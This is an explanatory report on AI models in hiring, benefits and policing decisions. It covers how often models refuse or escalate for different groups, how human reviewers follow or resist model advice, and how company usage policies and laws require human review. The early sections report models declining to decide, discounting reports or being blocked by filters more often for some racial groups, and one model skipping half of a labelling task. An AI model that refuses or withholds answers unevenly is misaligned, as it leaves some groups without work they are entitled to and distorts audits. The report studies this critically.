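Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to the patients being compared. Models in the earlier study could choose based on age or dependents, while those in the later study could choose based only on blame. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because three of the 14 pairs in the earlier study differed only in how much the patients drank, and the models still usually chose one. The results may also differ because the later study specified that the patients' behaviour made no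 medical difference, or because it used newer models. Only Llama 3.3 70B was clearly included in both studies.

The format also affected the result. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh session instead of after a series of similar ones, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. In a test on five of the models, changing the third option from "decide randomly" to "decline to choose" reduced its share from 79.3% to 59.1%.

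A lottery decides which of the two patients gets the kidney, and no doctor has to look at the case. If the model declines, the kidney stays unassigned until someone else chooses. Neither study let the models pass the case to a doctor, so their results don't measure how often the models would have escalated.

### Whether refusals depend on the person's group

If a model refuses or escalates more often for one group, that group waits longer or gets no answer, even if the decisions the model does make are fair. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model judges which urn a chip came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The model states how likely the report is to be true, and an answer of exactly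 50% treats the report as uninformative. The reports are true 80% of the time, and only the description of the participant changes.

The largest gap appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with high reasoning effort. It set the report aside in this way 46% of the time when the prompt described the participant as Black, and 9% when it described the participant as white. When it did use the report, it trusted Black participants slightly more (85% against 81%). Average trust combines the two:

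Black participants: 0.54 × 85% + 0.46 × 50% = 69%

white participants: 0.91 × 81% + 0.09 × 50% = 78%

An auditor who looked only at the reports the model used would have concluded that it slightly favoured Black participants.

By contrast, Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside, and GPT-5.6 Terra with low reasoning effort did so more often for white participants (47%) than for Black ones (35%). With Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could answer in 66% of cases with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one.

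Two obvious remedies backfired. When the researchers warned Luna, at low effort, that reports weren't always accurate, the rate rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white ones. When they told it to ignore the description, it set aside 63% to 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. It worked better to score the model over twelve rounds and show it after each one whether the report had been true. In four of the five setups, the racial gap in trust fell below two percentage points by the last rounds. An employer can't easily copy this, because it may take months to learn whether an applicant's reference was accurate.

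A game with chips is also very different from hiring. The closest evidence from hiring comes from Morla and colleagues, who tested how often models asked for more information and found no significant difference between groups.

Studies of other tasks have also found that models refuse more often for some groups than for others, but the groups are not always the same. In *VISTA* (2026), which asked models about people in photographs, Qwen2-VL refused for 51% of Asian people and 35% of Black people, while four of the six models hardly ever refused. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) had models label texts for offensiveness and politeness while playing a person from a given group. When that person was Black, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time.

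A higher refusal rate can also protect a group when the model is refusing to write abuse about its members, rather than refusing to read their applications. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims, and less often when they were Christians.

Refusals can distort an audit as well. Many applicants in the pymetrics data hadn't stated their race, so an auditor might ask a language model to infer it from their names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tried this on 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters and was right 89.3% of the time. An older program, pyethnicity, labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. But on the voters Haiku had labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of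 the time, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping the harder names.

The half of the voters that Haiku left out included a disproportionate number of older Black voters. Partly for that reason, the average age gap between White and Black voters in Haiku's labels was about ten years, while the true gap was 4.3 years.

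## What human reviewers correct and what they miss

Escalating a case improves the decision only if the person who receives it does better than the model would have. Reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice even when it is right. If a recruiter agrees with the model 95% of the time, that is not by itself evidence of automation bias, because she might have made the same choices without the model. Researchers have to compare what people decide when they see the model's recommendation with what they decide on their own.

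### Volunteers with a biased screening tool

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 528 online participants in the United States. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all about equally qualified. The fifth had the wrong experience for the job. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified men had to favour one group by two to one.

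In the first round, participants saw no recommendations. In each of the next three, they saw recommendations from a simulated model that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on three real résumé-ranking models of the kind that Wilson and Caliskan had audited. The severely biased model recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

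The table shows how often the model's recommendations favoured White candidates, and how often the participants' shortlists did.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: model | Well-paid jobs: people | Poorly paid jobs: model | Poorly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias, as in the real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
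| Moderate bias, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Severe bias, reversed | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

People showed no clear racial preference when they chose without a model's recommendations. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the model's. They showed some resistance only when the bias was severe, and even then they went along with it 85% to 91% of the time.

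The participants had little reason to resist the model's recommendations, though, because the four men were equally qualified. Following the model made no single shortlist worse, and the bias was much easier to see across hundreds of shortlists than in one. The experiment shows that reviewers adopt a model's preference between similar candidates, but it doesn't show that they would do so when another candidate is much better. Participants also chose the unqualified man in 15% of rounds, although the model never recommended him. The researchers excluded those rounds, so the results describe only people who were paying attention.

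Taking an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, seemed to help. Participants who took the test before making their choices chose about 13 percentage points less stereotypically than those who took it afterwards. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the researchers report no significant link between the test's effect and the model's recommendations. The test may have weakened people's own stereotypes without making them any less likely to follow the model.

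People who said the recommendations were unimportant to them were much less influenced by severe bias when it matched stereotypes. Their choices shifted by an average of 4 points in that case, but by 49 points when the bias went against stereotypes. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, working mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

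The researchers first had members of the public do two tasks. In one, which stood in for a job, people added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, which stood in for a loan, people received money, which then tripled, and decided how much to give back. The researchers then trained conventional machine-learning models to predict how well each person would do. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

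Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. The researchers told those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the advice only about 55% of the time, whichever model gave it, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

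Even so, the advice changed who got chosen. Without a model, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. A slight influence on each decision can produce a bias if it always goes in the same direction. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with a model as without one, so the generic model added its bias to theirs.

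The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A reviewer warned that a model may discriminate still doesn't know what to do about the two applicants on her screen.

### Recruiters at work

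Recruiters did better in the only one of these studies that used real vacancies. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a text-matching model lists 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can pick from the list or skip it, and can then search the database by hand.

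Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio of women's to men's chances of being chosen. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means women were chosen at 70% of the rate for men.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The model alone (its top candidates) | 0.710 |
| Recruiters picking from the model's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching by hand after checking the list | 0.876 |
| Both kinds of recruiter choice combined | 0.854 |
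| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched by hand | 0.813 |

The first four rows cover the same 37,070 vacancies. On those, working professionals who picked from the list instead of accepting its top candidates raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791. This closed a little over a quarter of the gap, so most of the imbalance remained, but it was a much larger correction than Wilson and colleagues' volunteers made with moderately biased recommendations.

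The searches that followed were more balanced than the picks from the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the model together achieve more than either alone, because the combined ratio was 0.854, compared with 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list. This comparison is weaker because recruiters chose when to skip, based partly on how difficult the job looked and its industry. If they skipped the list more often for trades that employ few women, that could explain the difference.

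It is also unclear what the recruiters were correcting. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, so they may not have known whom they were favouring. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been seeking variety, consciously or not. Or the model may have given weight to details that correlate with gender but mattered less to the recruiters.

Equal chances aren't necessarily the right result either, since the ratio compares all the women and men in the database, whatever work they are looking for. But the mix of jobs can't explain the whole difference, because men still had the advantage in 85% of 87 job categories when Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same field. More balanced shortlists didn't get fewer positive replies from candidates, so there was no sign that the people on them were less suitable.

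### Can review make a bad system acceptable?

A rule that requires human review can do harm even if the reviewers correct some mistakes. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, made this argument in 2022 after surveying 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies require. By assuming that people can, the policies make flawed and controversial algorithms look safe, and governments adopt the algorithms without fixing them. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

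Suppose a benefits office's staff wrongly deny 50 out of 1,000 eligible claimants. A new model would wrongly deny 100, so the public would object to it. The objections fade when the office promises that a person will review every denial. The reviewers catch 30 of the model's 100 mistakes, but 70 eligible claimants now go without money instead of 50. Whether review "works" therefore depends on whether it is compared with using the model alone or with not using the model. At Jobindex, recruiters' picks from the model's list were more balanced than the model's own choices but slightly less balanced than the choices of recruiters who ignored it, although the comparison involved different vacancies.

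Researchers disagree about whether people can oversee algorithms. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers evidence that they can, from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's staff see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. Some of the scores were wrong, and the staff overrode many of these. The score came from government records, but the staff also had the details of the call, which may be how they spotted the errors.

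*Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection. Some workers could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter foster care, but could still investigate whichever families they chose. They consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions. Giving workers access to it reduced children's later hospital visits for conditions associated with maltreatment, without raising the number of investigations, and if anything seemed to narrow disparities between groups. The experiment is good evidence that a person with a model can do better than a person without one, but weaker evidence about oversight, because it doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes the workers caught.

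Neither study answers the second half of Green's argument, because a hotline worker's success with one tool doesn't justify a rule that assumes every reviewer of every tool will succeed. Walter (2023) takes a middle position in a policy brief, arguing that people should supervise AI only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that use. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes making such tests compulsory. It accepts that oversight sometimes works, but in its authors' own experiment people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

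This is close to what Green asked for, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Many governments still presume that human review works. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes such review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government.

### What to show the reviewer

An operator can show a reviewer the model's recommendation, hide it, or reveal it only after she has made her own judgement. The operator can also tell her that the model passed the case on because it was unsure. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested some of these choices on cases that a model had escalated.

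Researchers asked 198 online participants whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred. The researchers chose these photographs so that the model's own guess was right half the time. The table shows how often participants were right. The two figures in the last column are calculated here from the published averages.

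| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model had deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues think the deferral notice led people to expect a difficult photograph and look harder. Two experts who worked with the photographs also did better with the notice, though the other effects differed between them.

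Showing people the model's guess without the notice raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The harm was larger because people also tended to struggle with the photographs the model got wrong. Without seeing the guess, they correctly judged about 66% of the photographs the model got right, but only about 51% of those it got wrong. They therefore had little basis for rejecting a wrong guess and were easily misled by it.

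If those two effects stayed the same, showing the guess would start to pay when the model was right about a share *p* of the escalated cases, where:

5.1 × *p* = 8.7 × (1 − *p*)

*p* = 8.7 / 13.8 = 63%

The model was right on 58% of the photographs it deferred, so hiding its guess was the better choice. If another operator's model were right on 70% of the cases it deferred, reviewers might benefit from seeing its recommendation. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably trust a more accurate model more, which would change both effects.

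People also relied on the model more when they were unsure. Seeing its guess raised agreement with it by about 12 points when their confidence in their own answers was low, and by about 5 points when it was high. This may partly explain why Wilson and colleagues' volunteers, who were choosing between equally good CVs, followed the model much more closely than the European professionals did. The professionals were comparing applicants who differed in obvious ways, and had just stated which characteristics they preferred.

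Asking the reviewer for an independent judgement first is a compromise. She records a provisional decision, sees the model's recommendation, and may then change her mind. She has to read the file before seeing the recommendation, which can still alert her to something she missed. Bondi and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that "cognitive forcing", a family of designs that includes this one, can reduce overreliance on AI. The disadvantage is that the reviewer spends as long on each file as she would without a model.

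The Jobindex results suggest that seeing the model's choices first doesn't always do harm. Recruiters there looked at the model's list before they searched by hand, and those searches were the most balanced of all. But the recruiters were looking for more candidates, not deciding whether to accept a recommendation about one person.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other tasks. Their task involved photographs, whereas a notice about a person could also harm that person. A recruiter might read "the model was unsure about this applicant" as a mark against the applicant it was supposed to help. An operator should test the wording on its own reviewers, using escalated cases. Ordinary cases may be too easy to show whether the wording helps, since individual volunteers were right about 96% of ordinary Serengeti photographs.

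### Workload, time and rare mistakes

Green also blames working conditions. He told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). Wilson and colleagues allowed less than a minute per CV to imitate real screening. Because they gave everyone the same time, their experiment can't show how much a slower review would have helped.

In the Jobindex data, the ratio of women's chances to men's among candidates on the model's list was 0.650 at the stage where recruiters saw summaries, 0.743 where they opened profiles, and 0.791 where they contacted candidates. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that more deliberation leads to fairer choices. The ratios also varied from month to month, plausibly because Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, but the researchers didn't measure that time directly.

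More time won't help much if there is almost nothing to find. Suppose a reviewer notices 70% of a model's mistakes and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, she would have these effects:

| Model's error rate | Mistakes she corrects | Correct answers she overturns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 100 fewer mistakes |
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 25 fewer mistakes |
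| 2% | 14 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 35 more mistakes |

With these figures, a reviewer working equally hard in every case improves accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 6.7% of the time. Below that rate, she introduces more mistakes than she corrects. This favours sending reviewers only the cases the model is uncertain about, which should contain more mistakes, rather than every case, though they would then miss the model's confident mistakes.

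The calculation also assumes that she stays equally alert, which she may not. A recruiter who has checked 50 recommendations and found nothing wrong has less reason to read the fifty-first closely. The research on airport screening supports this worry, but the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues doesn't. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that found recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. An employer that upgrades its model therefore can't assume that the same recruiters will keep catching the same share of its mistakes.

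## Company rules and laws on human review

Many rules require human review without requiring evidence that the reviewers improve decisions. The rules differ mainly in when they require review. Some require someone to check every decision before it takes effect, while others require checks only of decisions that go against the person affected, or only of those that person disputes afterwards. Some rules forbid using a model at all, even with a human in charge.

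An operator may have to follow several company rules and laws at once. A German employer that screens applicants with Claude, Anthropic's model, must comply with both Anthropic's usage policy and EU data protection law. A usage policy is part of the contract between a developer and its customers, so an employer that ignores it can lose access to the model. A rejected applicant generally can't enforce the policy, but she has rights of her own under data protection law.

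### Forbidden uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, 2026, bars customers from using its models to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes", such as whom to investigate, arrest, charge or release early. Because the ban covers suggestions, human review doesn't make such a use acceptable. A detective who asks Claude which of 200 tips to follow up first breaks the rule even if she then reads all 200 herself. Police and courts may still use the models for legal research.

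OpenAI's less restrictive *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, bar law-enforcement uses that OpenAI hasn't reviewed and approved. The same detective could sort her tips with an OpenAI model if her force had that approval, but OpenAI requires approved users to preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions.

OpenAI also prohibits using personal traits or profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, has imposed nearly the same ban since February 2025. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. A police force in the EU therefore can't use a model to rank residents by how likely they seem to offend based on profiling alone, but it may use one to help assess a suspect whom evidence already links to a burglary.

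The companies' bans allow exceptions. Anthropic may sign a contract that adapts its restrictions to a government customer's public mission, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI may exempt specific partners. Someone stopped by the police has no obvious way to find out whether the local force has such an agreement.

Welfare fraud detection is hard to classify under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic forbids scoring people on their trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent, and a fraud-risk score for a benefit claimant closely resembles such a score. Opening a fraud inquiry might also count as a law-enforcement decision to investigate, particularly if the inquiry could end in a prosecution. But a benefits office could argue that it is only checking eligibility, which Anthropic allows with human review. The policy's wording doesn't settle the question, so an office wanting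 to build something like Amsterdam's Smart Check on Claude would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

### Review before a decision takes effect

Anthropic has changed its rule on hiring several times.

| In force from | Anthropic's rule on hiring decisions |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | No automated decisions |
| June 2024 | A qualified professional must review the decision |
| September 2025 | The same, but only for "consumer-facing" outputs |
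| November 2026 | A qualified person must review any recommendation to screen, rank, advance or reject a candidate |

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced the ban with a requirement for review by a professional in the field, which expressly covered decisions about individuals. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) stated that the company's high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to "business to business interactions".

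That announcement left it unclear whether hiring was covered, and either reading was defensible. An employer could argue that a résumé score wasn't consumer-facing because it goes to the employer and the applicant never sees it. But the clause in force at the time, quoted in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers", and a rejection plainly affects the applicant.

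The November 2026 version removes the doubt, because it lists employment by name and no longer limits the rule to consumer-facing outputs. It also changes some employers' duties. Under the clause that ConductAtlas archived, an operator had to disclose its use of AI only if it presented the model's output directly to the person. Now it must disclose that use to anyone who is the subject of a decision based on a high-risk recommendation, even if only the employer saw the output. However, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, and *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties haven't changed.

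Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation and can now act if it suspects one. Anthropic can monitor what customers send to its models, but that won't normally show whether a recruiter opened an applicant's file before the rejection email went out.

#### What the rule means for an employer

An employer that lets Claude shortlist the fully documented applicants and sends everyone else to a recruiter still breaks Anthropic's policy, because advancing a candidate also needs human review.

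The ICO's example company has 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Even at one minute per applicant, reviewing them would take one recruiter 167 hours, or just over four working weeks. In one minute, the recruiter may also fail to notice that a backend engineer's PostgreSQL experience satisfies the SQL requirement.

An employer might save time by asking Claude for a single ranking of all 10,000 applicants. The policy requires a qualified person to review each "recommendation", and a ranking could count as one recommendation about 10,000 people. A recruiter who studied the top 200 names and approved the list would arguably have reviewed it without learning anything about the other 9,800. Anthropic presumably didn't intend to allow this, but the policy's wording doesn't rule it out.

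Under one of the two policy exclusions that matter for hiring, Anthropic doesn't require review when a model applies a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Rejecting every applicant who said they had no work permit would probably qualify. Rejecting everyone with a score below 60 wouldn't if the model had produced the score, because it would have used judgement to do so.

Anthropic also excludes internal summaries and analysis that aren't the final recommendation. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed saw this kind of AI output shaping their decisions. A recruiter could reject an applicant because of an incomplete summary, and the employer's use of AI might not count as a high-risk recommendation.

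#### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance, migration and essential government services. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* covered high-stakes "decisions" rather than "actions". The current version covers any step, including a transaction or a submitted form, that materially affects someone's rights, safety, important interests or ability to get essential services.

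The change makes sense for agents. Suppose an agent helping a woman claim housing benefit submits the form with the wrong income. The agent hasn't decided her claim, so the older rule arguably wouldn't apply, but the mistake could still cost her the money. Under the new wording, a person should review the form before the agent submits it, at least if the submission materially affects her access to the benefit.

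OpenAI makes no general exception for favourable outcomes. An approval can "materially affect" someone as much as a denial, so the rule, read literally, would require human review of both.

#### The AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act also applies before a decision takes effect, but it mainly governs how systems are designed. Developers must build high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and for deciding eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override it or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

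An employer could comply with Article 14 by letting the software handle most cases by itself while a trained recruiter monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

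The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, European job applicants have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

### Review of adverse decisions only

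Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision only for automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact" on someone's rights in areas such as employment, housing and social welfare. Under this policy, a company could let Google's Gemini models approve rental applications by themselves but would need human supervision to reject them.

Anthropic's narrower version lets an operator act without human review, where the law permits, on a recommendation that is "wholly favorable to the individual" in four situations: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval still needs human review, such as when a claimant applies for $600 a month and the model recommends $450.

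The companies' rules compare like this:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | November 2026 | November 2026 | December 2024 |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Review first | Review first | Human supervision |
| Shortlisting a job applicant | Review first | Review first, if it materially affects her | No review required |
| Granting a benefit in full | No review required | Review first, if it materially affects the claimant | No review required |
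| Denying a benefit | Review first | Review first | Human supervision |
| Suggesting whom the police should investigate | Forbidden | Needs OpenAI's approval | Not specifically mentioned |

Legislators have tried the same approach. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The bill didn't apply that restriction to promotions or pay rises. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

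#### Why adverse decisions get special treatment

The main argument for reviewing only adverse decisions is that wrongful denials usually do more harm than wrongful approvals. A claimant who gets everything she asked for also has no reason to want an official to review her file.

Exempting favourable decisions from review saves more work when a larger share of decisions are favourable. If a benefits office approves 900 of 1,000 claims, its staff have to review only 100. If an employer hires 100 of 10,000 applicants, exempting the hires leaves at least 9,900 files to review. A typical employer would therefore save almost no work at the final stage, but could save more at an early stage where most applicants advance.

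Anthropic doesn't explain why it left hiring, housing and credit out of its exemption, but there are good reasons to exclude them. Approving a loan can hurt a borrower who can't repay it, and giving one applicant a job or flat often means rejecting another.

#### When places are scarce

Suppose a city has 100 places in supported housing and 400 households apply. A model approves 60 households by itself, and human reviewers fill the other 40 places from the remaining 340 applications. Of the model's 60 choices, 48 are among the 100 households with the greatest need.

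The reviewers now have only 40 places for 52 of the neediest households. Even if they judge every case perfectly, they must turn away 12 households that should have been housed. All 12 got a careful human review, but it couldn't help them because the model had already assigned the other places.

Anthropic's exemption seems to allow this. A place in a city's supported housing is plausibly a public service, and granting it is wholly favourable to the household that gets it. The exemption depends on the effect on "the individual" and doesn't mention others waiting for a place. Anthropic requires human review for setting priority on a healthcare waiting list but exempts granting eligibility for a healthcare programme, and the two overlap if the programme is nearly full.

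The city could avoid the problem by treating the model's approvals as provisional until the reviewers had finished. Instead of examining all 400 files equally closely, the reviewers could concentrate on the weakest approvals and the strongest rejections, since those households are the most likely to be in the wrong group. But this means reviewing some favourable decisions, which a rule about adverse decisions doesn't require.

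The same problem can arise more slowly where there is no fixed number of places. If a benefits office pays too many ineligible claimants, it may run out of money and have to cut payments for everyone.

#### Mistakes that nobody sees

Reviewing only denials also hides errors in approvals, and those errors can be discriminatory. Suppose two groups each include 100 ineligible claimants, and the model wrongly approves 20 in the first group and 5 in the second. The reviewers see only the 80 and 95 denials, correctly uphold them all, and conclude that the model is working well. They don't see that ineligible claimants in the first group were four times as likely to be approved.

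A platform that has people review only its decisions to remove posts protects the users who wrote them, but not the people who can be harmed when a post threatening them is left up.

### Review on request

European law tends to provide for human review after a decision, if someone asks for it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

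The right has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or on consent, she can demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automatic decisions must include suitable safeguards.

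Unlike Google's policy, Article 22 also covers decisions in the person's favor. But few people will contest an approval, so the right to human intervention mostly helps those who received an unfavorable decision.

#### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee give final approval. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring agency. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender information about her, and she asked how the agency had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that the details were a trade secret and that it only supplied scores, while its clients made the decisions.

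The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also noted that a different ruling would leave a gap in the law, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the bank could say it didn't know how the agency had worked out the score.

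The court's reasoning probably applies to hiring software. Suppose a vendor uses a language model to score applicants, and an employer rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60. The vendor can't safely claim that it only makes recommendations, because its score may count as the decision. The court didn't set a figure for how heavily the employer must rely on the score, so an employer that follows it 70% of the time can't tell from the ruling whether the score counts as the decision.

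In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier to use, because a lender would no longer lose it merely for having employees who could assess the loan.

The UK already loosened its version in February 2026 but kept stricter limits on decisions based on particularly sensitive information, such as health data.

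#### Appeals against moderation

None of the three companies' policies names content moderation among the areas that need human review, and Anthropic expressly exempts moderation from its rules on surveillance. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post automatically, but for at least six months it must let the author complain free of charge. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which can't be made "solely on the basis of automated means". Small platforms are generally exempt.

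People who reported a post can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up, so the law covers decisions to keep posts as well as decisions to remove them.

Human review that happens only after a complaint misses the errors nobody complains about. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 20,000 of the removals are wrong. If one in ten of the wronged authors complains, and the staff get every complaint right, the platform will restore 2,000 posts and leave the other 18,000 down. A platform that counted only upheld complaints would also greatly underestimate its error rate, and the people who complain may not be typical of those it wronged.

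Responding to complaints is still an efficient use of reviewers' time. An author who insists that she was quoting a slur to criticise it tells the reviewer which decision to check and supplies context that the model didn't have.

#### American state laws

The United States has no general federal right to have a person review an automated decision. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have let people appeal adverse decisions about jobs, housing, credit and other important matters, with human review where technically feasible. Colorado has since replaced that act with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. Employers should check guidance written for the 2024 act against the new text.

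From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to let people opt out. A business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. In hiring, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works as intended without unlawful discrimination. A job applicant may therefore have fewer rights to a human decision than a loan applicant.

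#### Discrimination law

Under discrimination law, a court can hold an employer responsible for an unjustified racial gap in hiring whether a recruiter or a program caused it. Having a person approve each rejection is no defence if her decisions repeat the model's bias.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed Derek Mobley to pursue his age discrimination claim against Workday on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had objected that the group could be enormous, since employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. Lin replied that widespread discrimination wouldn't be a reason to deny people notice of the case. Her order was preliminary, and she did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

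Workday also argued that because its customers make their own hiring decisions, the applicants had too little in common for a single case. The judge thought they shared a central question, which was whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older people. A vendor that tells customers to keep a human in charge may still have to defend what its software recommended.

### What counts as real review

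Each of these rules relies on some idea of what a reviewer does, but they describe it in very different detail.

| Rule | Who reviews | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one | Review the recommendation "meaningfully", with authority to change it |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google | Not specified | "Supervision", not defined |
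| GDPR, in official guidance from 2018 | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | Consider all the relevant data |
| AI Act | Someone with competence, training, authority and support | Understand the system's limits and be able to override it |
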